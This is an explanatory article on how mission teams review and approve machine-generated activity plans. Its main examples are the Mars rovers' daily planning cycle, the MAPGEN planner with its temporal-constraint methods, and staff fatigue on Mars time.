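# Human review and approval of machine-generated plans in mission operations

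## Plans, constraints and approval in mission operations

Mission operations is the day-to-day work of running a spacecraft, a rover or a military force in the field. Much of this work is planning what the machine or force will do over the coming hours or days, in what order, and with what share of the available time, power and equipment. Since about 1990, space agencies and military staffs have used programs called planners to choose and order these activities. People then inspect, edit and approve the plan before it is carried out. The value of their approval depends on what information they have that the program lacks, and on how much of the plan they can read properly in the time available.

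### From goals to commands

A rover's day begins with goals, such as a geologist's request for the composition of a rock or an engineer's request to test a heater. The operations team turns the goals it accepts into an activity plan, a timed list of the rover's tasks: drive from 11:00 to 11:40, lower the spectrometer onto the rock, photograph the spot. Once the team has approved the plan, engineers derive from it a command sequence, the low-level instructions that the rover's computer executes. They check the sequence and transmit it. The rover carries it out without real-time human control, and the team uses the data it returns to help set the next day's goals.

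On Mars, distance forces people to work in this order. A radio signal takes about five to twenty minutes to travel one way, which rules out steering with a joystick, as Sherwood, Mishkin and colleagues point out in *An Integrated Planning and Scheduling Prototype for Automated Mars Rover Command Generation*. An operator who saw the rover heading for a ledge would be looking at a scene several minutes old, and the order to stop would take just as long to arrive. Contact is also limited. For the twin of Sojourner, the small rover that NASA landed in 1997, engineers counted on one transmission of commands and two of data per sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes. The team typically had twelve hours or less to receive the day's data, study them, agree on a plan, write and check the commands, and send them.

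Scale can make advance planning necessary even for missions close to home. Kichkaylo, vanBuskirk and colleagues describe in *Mixed-Initiative Planning for Space Exploration Missions* how planning for the International Space Station starts 12 to 18 months before a crew launches and ends in daily schedules that include even the astronauts' meals. Teams of specialists each plan one aspect of the stay, such as equipment or medical science, and compete for the astronauts' time. The flight director settles these conflicts. In a military example, *The MMP*, Strenzke and Schulte simulated a mission in which three unmanned aircraft scout a troop helicopter's route in advance, through corridors that open only at set times. A delay to one aircraft disrupts the others' schedules, so somebody has to plan all the timings together, even if the crew revises them in flight.

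### Hard constraints, preferences and flight rules

A hard constraint is a condition that a plan must satisfy to be valid, while a preference is a condition that improves a valid plan but is not required. In Strenzke and Schulte's scenario, the pickup zone is mandatory and the troops may land only at permitted times, but the drop zone named in the mission order is a preference. Their program normally assigns landing a cost of zero, but it assigns a negative cost to landing at the preferred site, so a plan that uses the site has a lower total cost than one that does not.

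Spacecraft operators also work under flight rules, which are standing safety rules such as never moving the arm while driving. Before a program can check a flight rule, engineers have to restate it as a condition on times, resources or states. Sherwood and colleagues give the example of a sensor that measures the rover's speed and needs two to three minutes to warm up before the rover moves. In their model, the activity of moving the rover can start only after the warm-up, reserves solar power and requires the target to be ready. A program can then test any timed list of activities against these requirements. The same method works for people. One rule in the space station planner that Kichkaylo and colleagues built keeps at least 90 minutes between the end of an astronaut's meal and the start of exercise.

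Rules of this kind are firm, though mission staff sometimes waive one after carefully considering the alternatives. A program can find the violation, but people with the authority to grant an exception must decide whether the case deserves one.

### Valid plans and good plans

Suppose a rover is free from 12:00 to 14:00 and can use up to 50 watt-hours of energy during that period. It can run only one instrument at a time. Scientists have asked for three observations.

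| Observation | Minutes | Watt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Colour panorama | 60 | 30 |
| Thermal scan of a slope | 45 | 20 |
| Composition of a rock, using the arm | 50 | 25 |

Together the requests need 155 minutes and 75 watt-hours. Operators call this oversubscription, meaning that the requests exceed the time, energy or data capacity available. Oversubscription can be deliberate. On the Mars Exploration Rovers, which landed in 2004, scientists chose observations when they had only rough figures for the rover's resources, and the mission encouraged them to request too much so that no capacity would go to waste. Bresina, Jónsson, Morris and Rajan, who worked on the rovers' planning software, describe the practice in a paper in *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling*, edited by Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan (2005).

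In the example, the plan can't include all three observations. The panorama and the thermal scan fit, taking 105 minutes and exactly the 50 watt-hours available. The thermal scan and the rock measurement also fit, taking 95 minutes and 45 watt-hours. The panorama and the rock measurement would fit in the available time, at 110 minutes, but they would use 55 watt-hours, which is too much. Each pair that fits can run in either order, so there are four valid plans with two observations.

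A reviewer can ask whether any such plan is valid under the stated rules. Software can settle this, because the check consists of addition and comparison and gives the same result whoever runs it. The reviewer can also ask whether the plan is good, given what the rules leave out. The minutes and watt-hours in the table do not help answer this, and neither does the number of observations, since all four plans contain two. The better plan may depend on whether the rover will drive off tomorrow and never reach this rock again, whether the drivers need the panorama to choose tomorrow's route, or whether the slope will lie in shadow after 13:00, which would make a late scan worth little.

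A program can choose between the plans if the scientists score each observation, but the scores depend on the scientists' judgement. If they give the rock 5 points, the panorama 4 and the thermal scan 2, the plan with the rock beats the plan with the panorama by 7 to 6, but it loses by 8 to 7 if they give the panorama 6. The right score for the panorama cannot be calculated from the table. Adding the scores also assumes that each observation has a fixed value of its own, which is false if, say, the thermal scan is interesting mainly as a companion to the rock measurement.

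Plans for real missions have many qualities to score. Bresina and colleagues judged it infeasible to encode everything that made a rover plan good. The scientists had preferences about when observations should happen and which cuts would do the least harm when resources ran short. Other qualities belonged to the plan as a whole, such as an acceptable pattern of resource use over the day, or how hard it would be for engineers to turn the plan into commands. Some planning programs also cannot represent certain kinds of preference. Strenzke and Schulte's planner could enforce a time limit but could not express a preference about timing.

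People may also be unable to state their preferences in advance. In *Help me make a dinner!*, Behnke, Leichtmann and colleagues (2017) discuss interviewing a user until the answers yield a single preference function. They object that the answers may be contradictory and that some preferences arise only during planning, when the person sees the options. Their running example is a cook planning a three-course menu, and they argue from general psychology without testing mission staff. The point still applies to missions, where a scientist may not know how much a panorama matters until they see a draft plan without it.

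A plan is valid only in the planner's model. ASPEN, the planner that Sherwood and colleagues used, in its basic form reserved all the memory an activity would fill as soon as the activity began. They compare this to using a whole tank of fuel at the start of a car journey. The error is on the safe side because it makes memory look scarcer than it is, and they developed a more accurate representation to remove it. A condition missing from the model is more dangerous because the planner will accept plans that violate it. Engineers call a planner brittle when it gives poor answers, without warning, in situations its model doesn't cover.

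### Approval gates

An approval gate is a fixed point where named people must accept the plan before work on it continues. For the Mars Exploration Rovers, the critical gate was a meeting where the person responsible for the activity plan presented it to scientists and mission specialists. They criticised the plan and, if all went well, accepted it with small changes. Engineers wrote commands from the plan only after it had been accepted.

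Responsibility is part of the reason a person should approve a plan even if software can check the rules. In the same collection, Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens list properties of planning problems and what the software should do to address each one. They recommend that the system support close scrutiny and final human approval when the stakes are high, and that it help operators explain their choice of plan when they must answer to others for it. These recommendations to designers are not based on an experiment, but they fit the rover meeting well, since the person presenting the plan had to defend it as well as sign it.

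A plan made by another person or a machine is hard to defend in this way. Kichkaylo and colleagues argue that people will approve even a good plan only if they can see that it is valid and reasonably efficient. They doubt that an explanation attached to the finished plan would help, because by then the plan is too complex to follow and the reviewers' concerns come too late. If they are right, a reviewer who first sees a large plan at the approval stage can do little except trust it or send it back. Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough independent checking.

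### Manual planning for Sojourner

This difficulty did not arise in quite the same form when people built the plans themselves. Spacecraft teams traditionally planned by hand and used software mainly to simulate the plans and flag broken flight rules. The Sojourner rover is a well-documented example.

Scientists gave the rover engineers pictures from the rover or its lander with the interesting rocks circled. The engineers then assembled one day's events and commands by hand, for transmission the following day. They had two main tools. The Rover Control Workstation showed the terrain in stereo through shuttered goggles, and an operator moved a three-dimensional model of the rover across the scene to choose a safe path. The workstation also checked individual commands against constraints and estimated how long the sequence would run and how much data it would produce. The Web Interface for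 Telescience was for planning the science. Together, the tools estimated some resource use and identified certain flight rule violations.

Neither tool could fix the problems it found. If a sequence ran too long, an engineer had to decide what to shorten, edit the sequence, and run the check again, and the edit might cause a new violation elsewhere. In the example of the three observations, such a tool could report that the panorama and the rock measurement together exceed the energy limit, provided somebody had given it that rule, but it would not propose the thermal scan instead.

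Sherwood and colleagues judged the process too laborious to sustain every day, even for Sojourner's two-month mission. It was error-prone and tired the operators, and the time set aside for writing and checking commands left scientists less time to choose targets. Sherwood and colleagues were arguing for their own replacement for the process, but the twelve-hour turnaround supports their judgment.

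Their replacement was ASPEN, which works by iterative repair. It takes the conflicts in a draft plan one at a time and tries remedies such as moving, deleting or adding an activity, until no conflicts remain or a time limit runs out. After the mission, the team tested ASPEN by rebuilding the plans for two of Sojourner's days. Sol 18, with 197 activities, took the program 41 seconds, and sol 28, with 110 activities, took 6 seconds. The original plans had taken people several hours. The team called the resulting command sequences "very similar" to the ones engineers had written, but gave no more precise comparison. The program's times also exclude about ten working weeks spent writing the rover's rules and constraints into the model.

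The program quickly produced valid plans, but the model did not yet include any measure of a plan's worth, which the team identified as something to add later. The team did not propose to remove the operators, who still had to pick destinations and targets from the images. Operators could also insert, change or delete activities in ASPEN's schedule and have the program repair any resulting conflicts.

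In mixed-initiative planning, a person and a program both add to, change and check the same plan. Mark Burstein and Drew McDermott set out the idea in 1996, and Bresina and colleagues summarise its purpose as collaboration between a person and an automated system to build a high-quality plan. Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens define it more strictly. They require the contributions of person and program to alternate and converge on one solution, and also to differ in kind. A program that only flags errors in a finished plan does not meet the first requirement, and neither does one that takes in goals and returns a complete plan in a single step.

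Early systems of this type came from military and logistical planning. *TRAINS-95* (Ferguson, Allen and Miller, 1996) addressed problems that neither the human nor the computer could solve alone. *Rationale-Supported Mixed-Initiative Case-Based Planning* (Veloso, Mulvehill and Cox, 1997) described a system that helped people plan military deployments by suggesting similar past plans and plausible ways to modify them. NASA chose a mixed-initiative planner, MAPGEN, over a push-button one for the two rovers it landed in 2004 because it wanted the mission staff's expertise in the plan.

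## The daily planning cycle of the Mars Exploration Rovers

NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on opposite sides of Mars in January 2004, and each needed a new plan every sol. A rover sent its data to Earth late in the Martian afternoon and then shut down for the night. Before it started up again, a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in Pasadena, California, had to find out how the last plan had gone, decide what to do next and prepare the commands.

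The team had at most 19.5 hours for all of this, according to Bresina, Jonsson and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*. It wanted the newest data before it started, and it had to finish by the Martian morning. Activity planning took a small share of that time. *A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009) puts it at up to four hours per sol early in the mission. The team spent the rest reading the data, choosing observations, and writing and checking commands, with meetings and shift changes in between.

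### From new data to a list of observations

One downlink shift studied the data from the rover, and two uplink shifts prepared the commands to send back. *Best Practices in Shift Handover Communication* (Parke and Mishkin, 2005) charts a typical day from Spirit's first 85 sols. On that day the downlink shift worked from 15:00 to 01:00, Earth time. Its engineers assessed the rover's condition while scientists, in groups of about ten with themes such as geology or the atmosphere, examined the new results and worked out what they wanted next. The first uplink shift arrived at 18:00, and the downlink staff briefed it face to face.

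At 19:00 most of both shifts joined the Science Operations Working Group, the meeting that chose the rover's activities for the next sol. About 66 people attended the two-hour meeting. Scientists argued for competing proposals, engineers commented on them, and the group settled on one set of requests. A program called the Science Activity Planner tracked how much data and energy the requests would use, but the group did not have to keep them within the limits. When a reporter for Today followed the preparations for Opportunity's sol 47, the draft was already well over budget, as Steve Squyres, who led the science team, preferred.

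The planning meeting was large, at 66 people, but its size helped with later checks. Parke and Mishkin, drawing on research in nursing, oil drilling and air traffic control, argue that shift handovers go wrong when outgoing and incoming workers understand the situation differently, and that an account of problems and intentions corrects this better than a list of what was done. The uplink engineers had heard why the scientists wanted each observation. If the scientists asked for several measurements of atmospheric haze at least 30 minutes apart, an engineer who knew only the list of observations could keep every measurement and still ruin the series by scheduling them too close together. The team entered requirements like this one through a separate program, the Constraint Editor, so that the planner could enforce them.

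### The Tactical Activity Planner and the approval meeting

The requests then went to the Tactical Activity Planner (TAP), the person responsible for the next sol's activity plan. The TAP merged them with the engineers' tasks and used MAPGEN to arrange everything within the flight rules and available resources, which meant dropping some requests. The TAP then took the finished plan to the activity plan approval meeting.

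The scientists and mission specialists at this meeting saw the whole plan and could ask for minor modifications. A scientist might ask why an observation had disappeared or moved to a colder hour. The TAP, who also signed off on the plan's validity, had to explain the reason for the change and could not just say that the software had made it. Bresina and colleagues give this need to explain changes as one reason TAPs preferred to build a plan in small pieces.

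*My first day roving on Mars*, a trainee's account of a first shift on Opportunity in 2013, describes the job in more detail. By then, the job included integrating the command sequences. The day was supposed to be easy. The scientists, most of them on the telephone, picked the easier of two rocks to reach, and the rover was to drive a couple of metres towards it and take some pictures. The TAPs found that even this drive would drain the battery dangerously low, because two long observations on the previous sol had left it at 80% charge. They added a morning nap so that the solar panels could recharge it. After several more revisions, the plan cleared the required threshold by 0.1 amp-hour.

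Meanwhile the rover planners, the engineers who wrote the driving commands, had noticed a small rock in the way. Opportunity would have to straddle it, and the rover's arm hangs slightly low when stowed for driving. They rotated a three-dimensional simulation on the screen for everyone to see. A scientist asked whether the rover could raise its arm. The tactical uplink lead, who headed the planning shift, ruled that out because the arm bobs on rough ground. The team decided to stop in front of the rock and photograph it. In a last walk-through, people called out "check!" to confirm that the plan represented their part correctly.

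Software could calculate the battery shortfall, but recognizing the danger to the arm took people who knew how the arm behaved on a bumpy drive. The team dealt with both problems while building the plan, hours before the last check. This account is one trainee's memory of one shift, nine years into the mission, but it suggests that a record of the formal meetings alone would leave out much of what reviewers caught.

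### Writing, checking and sending the commands

Once the meeting had approved the activity plan, engineers turned it into command sequences. By 2009 they were exporting MAPGEN's schedule to a spreadsheet and adding by hand the housekeeping commands that MAPGEN did not track. A script then produced the master sequence, which called the others in order. The rover planners wrote the drive and arm movements separately, using the Rover Sequencing and Visualization Program. According to Tech Briefs, this tool combined a three-dimensional view of the terrain with modules of the rover's flight code. The planners could therefore rehearse a sequence before committing to it.

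When all the sequences were ready, the team combined them and ran a simulation that looked for timing errors and broken flight rules. If it found a violation, the engineers either edited the sequence and ran the simulation again or formally waived the rule. According to Barrett and colleagues, they could waive a rule if analysis had shown that it did not apply in the circumstances, or if the rover was already in trouble and the forbidden action would reduce the danger.

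In 2004 the first uplink shift also handed over the validated plan during this stage, spending an hour going over it with the second shift, which would see it through to transmission. Parke and Mishkin thought the timing risky because so little time remained to recover from a misunderstanding. They cite a study of American air traffic control in which a quarter of operational errors occurred in the first 15 minutes after one controller had briefed the next. But the handover also put the plan in front of people who had not made it. The final check was the radiation approval ("radiation" is the engineers' word for transmitting to a spacecraft). The tactical leads, who ran the shifts, took part in all the major meetings and could remind the others what the team had decided and why.

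Five years later the team held three inspections in a planning day. After the working group chose the activities, the staff met again to approve the master schedule, using reports on its validity and a visualisation of the drive and arm movements. They approved the individual sequences at another meeting before combining them, and approved the combined set after the simulation. Reviewers therefore saw the same sol in several forms, and a visualisation of the rover driving on a slope might reveal a danger that was not apparent on the timeline.

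### Late plans and missed faults

A late plan left less time for every later step. The original staffing scheme allowed four hours of margin a day, and key people could stay past the end of their shift. The team could also plan less for the rover to do. On the trainee's first day, the team finished two hours later than usual and planned a shorter drive. If a meeting rejected a plan, the TAP would have had to rebuild it during hours that the sequence writers needed, but nobody appears to have published how often this happened.

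The team was at real risk of missing the deadline altogether. In the latest rehearsal before a readiness review in early December 2003, a month before the first landing, it failed to complete its sequences on two days out of five, according to *Mars Exploration Rover Flight Operations Technical Consultation* (Leckrone, Null and colleagues, 2009). In that report, NASA's own safety engineers reviewed the preparations and the first weeks on Mars. Cynthia Null, the review's human factors specialist, gathered that the project's doctors would have been willing to give the staff a day off and skip a sol if they needed it.

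There also seems to be no published count of the faults that people found at the approval meetings, or of those that got through. The closest evidence is indirect. Barrett and colleagues call violations in the final simulation rare, and they mention an occasional mistake from earlier editing that staff found and repaired by hand. They also thought that so much manual work gave people many chances both to make errors and to recover from them. Their account describes a practised team in 2009. Without a count, we can't tell whether a meeting accepted nearly every plan because the plans were good or because people missed the faults.

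Some on the project believed that an error on the ground could do only limited harm. In December 2003 Null found the team relying on the rovers' fail-safe features to protect them from bad sequences. Team members told her that the rovers had rejected such sequences before. She replied that this proved only that the rovers could detect some bad sequences, and she urged the team to verify sequences carefully before sending them. If the team was right, a fault missed at every meeting would mean losing some science but not the rover.

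### Living on Mars time

The reviewers were also tired. A sol is about 39 minutes longer than an Earth day, so a team that works through every Martian night has to start that much later each day. Management chose this schedule, known as Mars time, after a study that scored staffing schemes out of 1,000 points. *Choosing Mars-Time* (Bass, Wales and Shalin, 2004) reports that full mission return was worth 400 points, staff morale 100, and other human factors another 100. Mars time did best on commanding the rover every sol and on coping with surprises. It did worse on sustainability. According to the study, people could keep it up without a break for only about 30 sols, and the rovers' planned mission was 90 sols.

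*The Effects of the Mars Exploration Rovers (MER) Work Schedule Regime* (DeRoshia, Colletti and Mallis, 2008) reports a study of 30 volunteers from a staff of about 250. They wore motion sensors on their wrists and kept logs of work and sleep. The study compared periods on Mars time with periods on an ordinary 24-hour day.

| Measure | Earth time | Mars time |
|---|---|---|
| Average work shift (17 people) | 8.8 hours | 10.4 hours |
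| Average sleep, self-reported (22 people) | 8.2 hours | 6.9 hours |

On Mars time, 26% of shifts ran longer than 12 hours. Of the 22 people whose answers the researchers analysed, 82% reported more fatigue and 55% reported poorer concentration. Half found the schedule difficult, but nearly a quarter found it easy. The participants were volunteers who filled in their logs only when they had time, so the busiest people may have left the largest gaps. The study measured sleep, activity and mood, but not whether tired people approved worse plans.

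The scientists may have fared worse than these averages suggest. Jim Rice, a member of the rover science team, told SpaceNews that most of the team was getting four to five hours of sleep a night, and that he was loving every minute of it. The engineers were scheduled to work four days on and three days off, and mostly did so outside emergencies. When Null visited in March 2004, she found that the science teams ignored this schedule. Some people worked on sequences or data for four days and then did science on their three days off, often at times that had shifted by eight to ten hours. Others told her they were exhausted but unwilling to leave.

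Managers regarded this as the scientists' own choice, and at least one person told Null that the scientists did not hold mission-critical positions. Leckrone and colleagues disagreed, because the scientists set each day's strategy and needed to think clearly to do it. The approval meeting strengthens their objection, because scientists were there to judge matters the flight rules did not cover, such as whether a cut had made an observation pointless, and no duty limit applied to them.

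Staff had to work to keep track of time on both Earth and Mars. Many bought watches adjusted to run on Mars time, but the dials did not distinguish morning from evening, and the daylight outside was no guide. Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society (2020) summarises the findings of Zara Mirmalek's ethnography of the team, *Making Time on Mars*, as breakdowns in technology and communication, informal workarounds, and extra work to support the technology. Bass and colleagues, who lived on the schedule while they studied it, report that one person fell asleep at a motorway entrance and another walked into a wall. They add that long night shifts cause similar accidents in other professions.

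### Planning before the data arrived

Spirit's team stopped working on Mars time on 29 March 2004 and Opportunity's on 6 April. Their shifts then fell between 07:00 and 21:00, which was possible partly because the work had become faster. Bass and colleagues reported that the whole process took 19 hours when the mission began and an average of 8 hours by the start of its extension. They attributed the change to better automation, more training and experience.

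The rovers still ran on Mars time, and on some days their data arrived after the team had to start planning. The staff called these restricted sols and planned two sols ahead. Opportunity's scientists resisted at first, putting off settling the plan until after the working group had met, as they had done on Mars time, in the hope of fresh data. As Earth and Mars time drifted further apart, late changes could no longer reach the rover in time, and the team turned to more generic plans covering several sols. When they found something exciting, the scientists went back to a partial Mars time to keep up with it.

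Bass and colleagues saw an advantage in the switch to Earth time, because people now worked from the data they had. On Mars time, they had often delayed decisions to wait for data relayed by orbiting spacecraft, and then had to finish in less time than the process called for. But on Earth time, reviewers approved activities without knowing the rover's latest condition, such as whether a drive had ended short of its target or in soft sand. The team limited this risk by allowing only one drive and one use of the arm per planning shift, so the rovers did less in a week. A Friday plan usually covered three sols, and the rover could still use its instruments on the sols without a drive.

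Activity planning also became faster. The team began each day with a skeleton plan, a spreadsheet showing when the rover would be awake, when it would communicate and how much energy it would have left. Preparing one for a single sol often took less than 15 minutes. Scientists could see from it how much they could reasonably request, so there was less to cut later. By 2009, activity planning often took less than 45 minutes for up to three sols, and the TAP's session with MAPGEN had mostly become an inspection. At that rate, a three-sol plan took less than 15 minutes per sol, compared with up to four hours in early 2004. Most of the time was saved because the team knew what a normal sol looked like, so an unusual sol would have benefited less.

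### Shorter cycles for Curiosity and Perseverance

The Curiosity mission, which landed in 2012, drew on lessons from the rovers that landed in 2004. JPL's *Science Operations* describes a plan for the team to work on Mars time for about 90 days, with two shifts and 12 to 16 hours for each cycle. The team would then move to one shift, with a target of 8 hours or less per cycle.

JPL intended to save part of the time by combining meetings and roles. The opening science meeting would become part of the main working group meeting, where scientists and engineers would also approve the activity plan. In the long cycle, a second scientist would take over from the chair partway through the day to protect the scientists' intentions and confirm that every instrument sequence had passed validation. In the 8-hour cycle, the chair would do both jobs, which would avoid a handover and the misunderstandings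 that come with it but lose a second person's review. A documentarian would still record why the group had chosen one observation over another.

Management also set firmer limits on work schedules to reduce fatigue. Andrew Mishkin, who helped plan the mission, told Scientific American that Curiosity was the first rover with a fixed limit on Mars time, set at three months, and that people were scheduled to work no more than four days in a row. When the rover fell behind, officials wanted to stay on Mars time past the 90th sol, but they put it to a vote and the staff refused.

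On these later missions, the team may finish the plan before the last meeting of the day. Mars Daily's *A Day in the Life of a T-DOC* describes a rover team that monitors power and data volumes earlier in the day, locks its plan, and then goes over it once more in the final meeting. Perseverance's team also began on Mars time, according to the US Geological Survey, and planned through the Martian night much as Spirit's had. The rover later received an onboard planner, which JPL engineers contrast with the older practice of fixing every start time on the ground and adding margin in case an activity ran long.

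## How MAPGEN kept a plan valid while people edited it

MAPGEN was the program in which the Tactical Activity Planner (TAP) assembled each sol's plan for a Mars Exploration Rover. Sojourner's tools had flagged violations of a rule only after an operator made them, and MAPGEN's designers wanted to prevent them. In *MAPGEN*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues give the example of a picture that the rover must take between 10:10 and 10:30. A tool that only checks plans lets the operator move the picture to 11:00 and then shows a warning, whereas MAPGEN did not let the operator drag it past 10:30.

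*Activity Planning for the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Bresina, Jonsson and colleagues, 2004) describes the work as adapting constraint-based planning to a mixed-initiative setting. Unlike a planner that works alone, MAPGEN did not control every change to its plan. It had to handle an operator dragging, adding or deleting an activity at any moment, and respond quickly enough not to hold the operator up.

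### The programs inside MAPGEN

The TAP worked in APGEN, a plan editor that JPL had already used on several missions. APGEN showed each activity at a definite time on a timeline and simulated the day forward to calculate resources such as energy. It could not represent relations between activities, and it could flag problems but not help fix them. Bresina and colleagues kept APGEN as the front end because the mission required it.

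EUROPA, a constraint engine from NASA's Ames Research Center, ran behind APGEN. It treated the start and end times of every activity as unknowns and worked out which values the constraints allowed. The two programs held separate copies of the plan, which MAPGEN kept synchronised. When the TAP moved an activity in APGEN, EUROPA received the change and worked out the new times, which went back to APGEN for display and simulation.

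MAPGEN also broke activities down into parts. A measurement with the alpha particle X-ray spectrometer, an instrument on the rover's arm that identifies chemical elements in rock, might become 100 seconds of moving the arm, 480 seconds of switching the instrument on, eight hours of collecting data and 60 seconds of switching it off. The program added supporting activities too, because a drive, for example, required the rover's computer to be on.

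Neither APGEN nor EUROPA gave scientists a convenient way to enter conditions for a particular sol, so the developers added the Constraint Editor. This tool read the list of activities, let users add or change the conditions connecting them, and passed the result to MAPGEN. According to NASA, the day's lead scientist and a mission engineer entered the conditions together and found it very difficult to avoid omissions and errors. If they left out the required spacing between haze measurements, for example, MAPGEN could produce a valid plan that yielded useless data.

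### Simple temporal networks

EUROPA stored the timing constraints as a simple temporal network. Dechter, Meiri and Pearl set out and analysed this representation in *Temporal constraint networks* (1991). Each event in the network, such as the start of a drive, is a time point. A constraint sets a lower and an upper bound on the difference between two time points. The network also includes an origin, a time point fixed at zero, so clock times can be expressed as differences from it.

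Take, for example, two activities that must not overlap. T1 lasts 15 minutes and may start between minutes 15 and 25. T2 may start between minutes 30 and 45. If T1 comes first, T2 must start at least 15 minutes after T1 starts:

T2 − T1 ≥ 15

Suppose the operator now fixes T1 at minute 20. The earliest start for T2 rises from minute 30 to 35. The program carries each new bound over to the neighbouring time points until no bound changes, a process engineers call propagation.

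If T2 has to come first, there is no solution, because T1 must start by minute 25 and T2 cannot start before minute 30. To find such contradictions, the program represents each constraint as an arrow between two time points, labelled with the maximum number of minutes by which the second may follow the first. The arrow from the origin to T1 is labelled 25. The arrow from T1 to T2 is labelled zero at most, since T2 may not start after T1, and T2's duration lowers the label further. The arrow from T2 back to the origin is labelled −30, because the origin is at least 30 minutes before T2. The labels around this loop add up to −5 or less, which is impossible because it would put the origin at least five minutes before itself.

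Dechter and colleagues prove that a network has a solution exactly when it contains no negative cycle of this kind. Such a cycle is therefore proof that the constraints conflict, and a person can check it by addition if the list of constraints is short enough to read.

Another of their results made MAPGEN's editing functions possible. After full propagation, every time within a point's bounds belongs to at least one complete schedule. A program can therefore fix the time points one by one, in any order, without having to undo a choice, as long as it narrows the remaining bounds after each one. This meant MAPGEN could store a flexible plan, with a range for each time point, and show the TAP one schedule that fitted it.

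### Where the constraints came from

| Constraint | Who or what set it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model constraint | Engineers, when they described the rover and its flight rules | The arm must not move during a drive |
| Daily constraint | Scientists and TAPs, for one sol's plan | Haze measurements must be at least 30 minutes apart |
| Expedient constraint | The planner, while building the plan | This arm movement comes before this drive |

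The planner needs expedient constraints because a simple temporal network cannot represent an either-or condition. For example, the flight rule about the arm allows the arm to move before or after the drive, so the planner picks one order and adds it as a constraint. Ten such pairs of activities give 1,024 possible combinations of orders. The planner has to search for a good combination, although it can quickly check the times for any one of them.

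An expedient constraint restricted the TAP as firmly as a flight rule did, although no scientist or engineer had asked for it. *Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies* (Bresina and Morris, 2006) points out that MAPGEN's interface did not show these constraints. A TAP who could not move an activity any further had no direct way to see whether the cause was a flight rule or a constraint the program had added arbitrarily.

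### Moving an activity

In *Drudgery Relieving Commands for Mixed Initiative Planning*, Barrett and Starbird call active constraint enforcement arguably the most used feature of MAPGEN. The TAP used it mainly through the constrained move. While the TAP dragged an activity, MAPGEN kept it within the range the network allowed. When the TAP released it, MAPGEN calculated new times for all the activities the move affected. The resulting plan always satisfied the network's constraints, because every time within the range belonged to at least one complete schedule that satisfied them.

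Often many schedules would have satisfied the constraints after a move, and a TAP would soon have lost track if the program had picked one at random. MAPGEN picked one close to the schedule the TAP already had. It kept a reference schedule, normally the last one on the screen, and updated the plan as follows:

1. Take a time point and look up its time in the reference schedule.
2. If that time lies within the point's current bounds, use it. If it is too early, use the earliest time allowed, and if it is too late, use the latest.
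3. Propagate the effect of this choice, then go on to the next time point.

In the example with two activities, the reference schedule has T1 at minute 20 and T2 at minute 30. They overlap, since T1 would run until minute 35, but a reference schedule need not be valid. The planner puts T1 before T2. T1 can start between minutes 15 and 25, so it stays at its reference time of 20. Propagation then raises T2's earliest start to 35, so T2 moves from 30 to 35.

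The team called this minimal perturbation, though the procedure does not guarantee the smallest possible change. If it had considered T2 first, T2 would have stayed at 30 and T1 would have moved from 20 to 15. Either way, one activity moves by five minutes. But if a third activity had to follow T2 and was scheduled immediately after it, keeping T1 at 20 would delay two activities, while moving T1 would change only one. A TAP waiting at the screen was probably better served by a quick answer close to the old plan than by a slower, optimal one.

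When planning began, MAPGEN had no earlier schedule to stay close to, so it built the first reference schedule from nominal start times, which could be fairly arbitrary. It adjusted these times to satisfy the scientists' constraints but not yet the flight rules.

The reference schedule also gave the TAP a limited way to set a preferred time. A scientist could require a spectrometer reading between 10:00 and 15:00 but could not state a preference for noon. The TAP could move the reading to noon, and MAPGEN would keep it there as long as the constraints allowed. For more complicated preferences, the TAP had to tighten and loosen hard constraints by trial and error, which Bresina and colleagues considered too slow and primitive.

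A constrained move preserved the order of activities that could not overlap. If the TAP dragged a drive towards a later arm movement, the arm movement shifted later so that the drive still came first. To change the order, the TAP used a super-move. MAPGEN removed the activity from the plan, along with its parts and supporting activities, and the TAP dropped it at the desired time. The planner then looked for a valid plan with the activity as close as possible to that time. If it found none, the plan stayed as it was before the super-move.

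### Adding requests from the hopper

Requests not yet in the plan were kept in a separate window called the hopper. The TAP could select several of them and have the planner insert them wherever they fitted, or choose a single activity and indicate roughly when it should happen. TAPs rarely used another function, which planned everything at once. Any activity the TAP removed from the plan went back to the hopper.

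To insert a request, the planner tried an order for the activities that could not overlap and propagated the consequences. When it ran into a conflict, it undid a choice and tried another. An exhaustive search could have kept the TAP waiting far too long, so the designers limited the search effort for each activity according to its priority. Once an activity reached its limit, the planner rejected it and went on with the others. The search also had a timeout.

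This made the planner responsive, but a rejection no longer proved that the activity could not fit, because the planner might have used up its allowance before finding a place for it. A negative cycle did prove that the activity was incompatible with the constraints then in force. The planner also built each addition on the orderings it had already chosen, so an early decision could block a later request that would have fitted in a different arrangement. A TAP who left a rejected observation in the hopper might therefore have been giving up science that the rover had time for.

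### Energy

EUROPA's guarantee covered only timing. According to Bresina and Morris, all the constraints in its network for the rovers were temporal, and the TAP had to judge matters such as the best use of the battery without the planner's help. APGEN calculated energy, but it needed a schedule with a definite time for every activity.

A flexible plan represents many schedules, which can use different amounts of energy. For instance, a heater has to run longer in the cold of the morning than at noon. Simulating one schedule in APGEN therefore did not establish how much energy the others would use. When the TAP moved an observation, MAPGEN kept the plan within its timing constraints, but the new plan could still drain the battery too far. The TAP therefore had to recheck energy use after editing, largely as Sojourner's engineers had done.

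### Conflict reports

When an activity did not fit, MAPGEN could extract the negative cycle and show it as the explanation. TAPs found these explanations useful when editing constraints. The Constraint Editor dealt only with whole activities and the constraints people entered, so each conflict was short. It showed conflicts one at a time for correction.

During planning, a conflict report could contain hundreds of constraints. Bresina and colleagues found that only the developers used these reports, for debugging. Much of the length came from breaking activities into parts. The network had no single number for the length of an X-ray measurement, so the report of a conflict that depended on that length listed every arm movement and switching operation within the measurement. The rules against overlap also applied to these small parts. The contradiction often involved orderings that the TAP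 had never seen, because the planner had ordered the existing activities before the new activity's constraints took effect.

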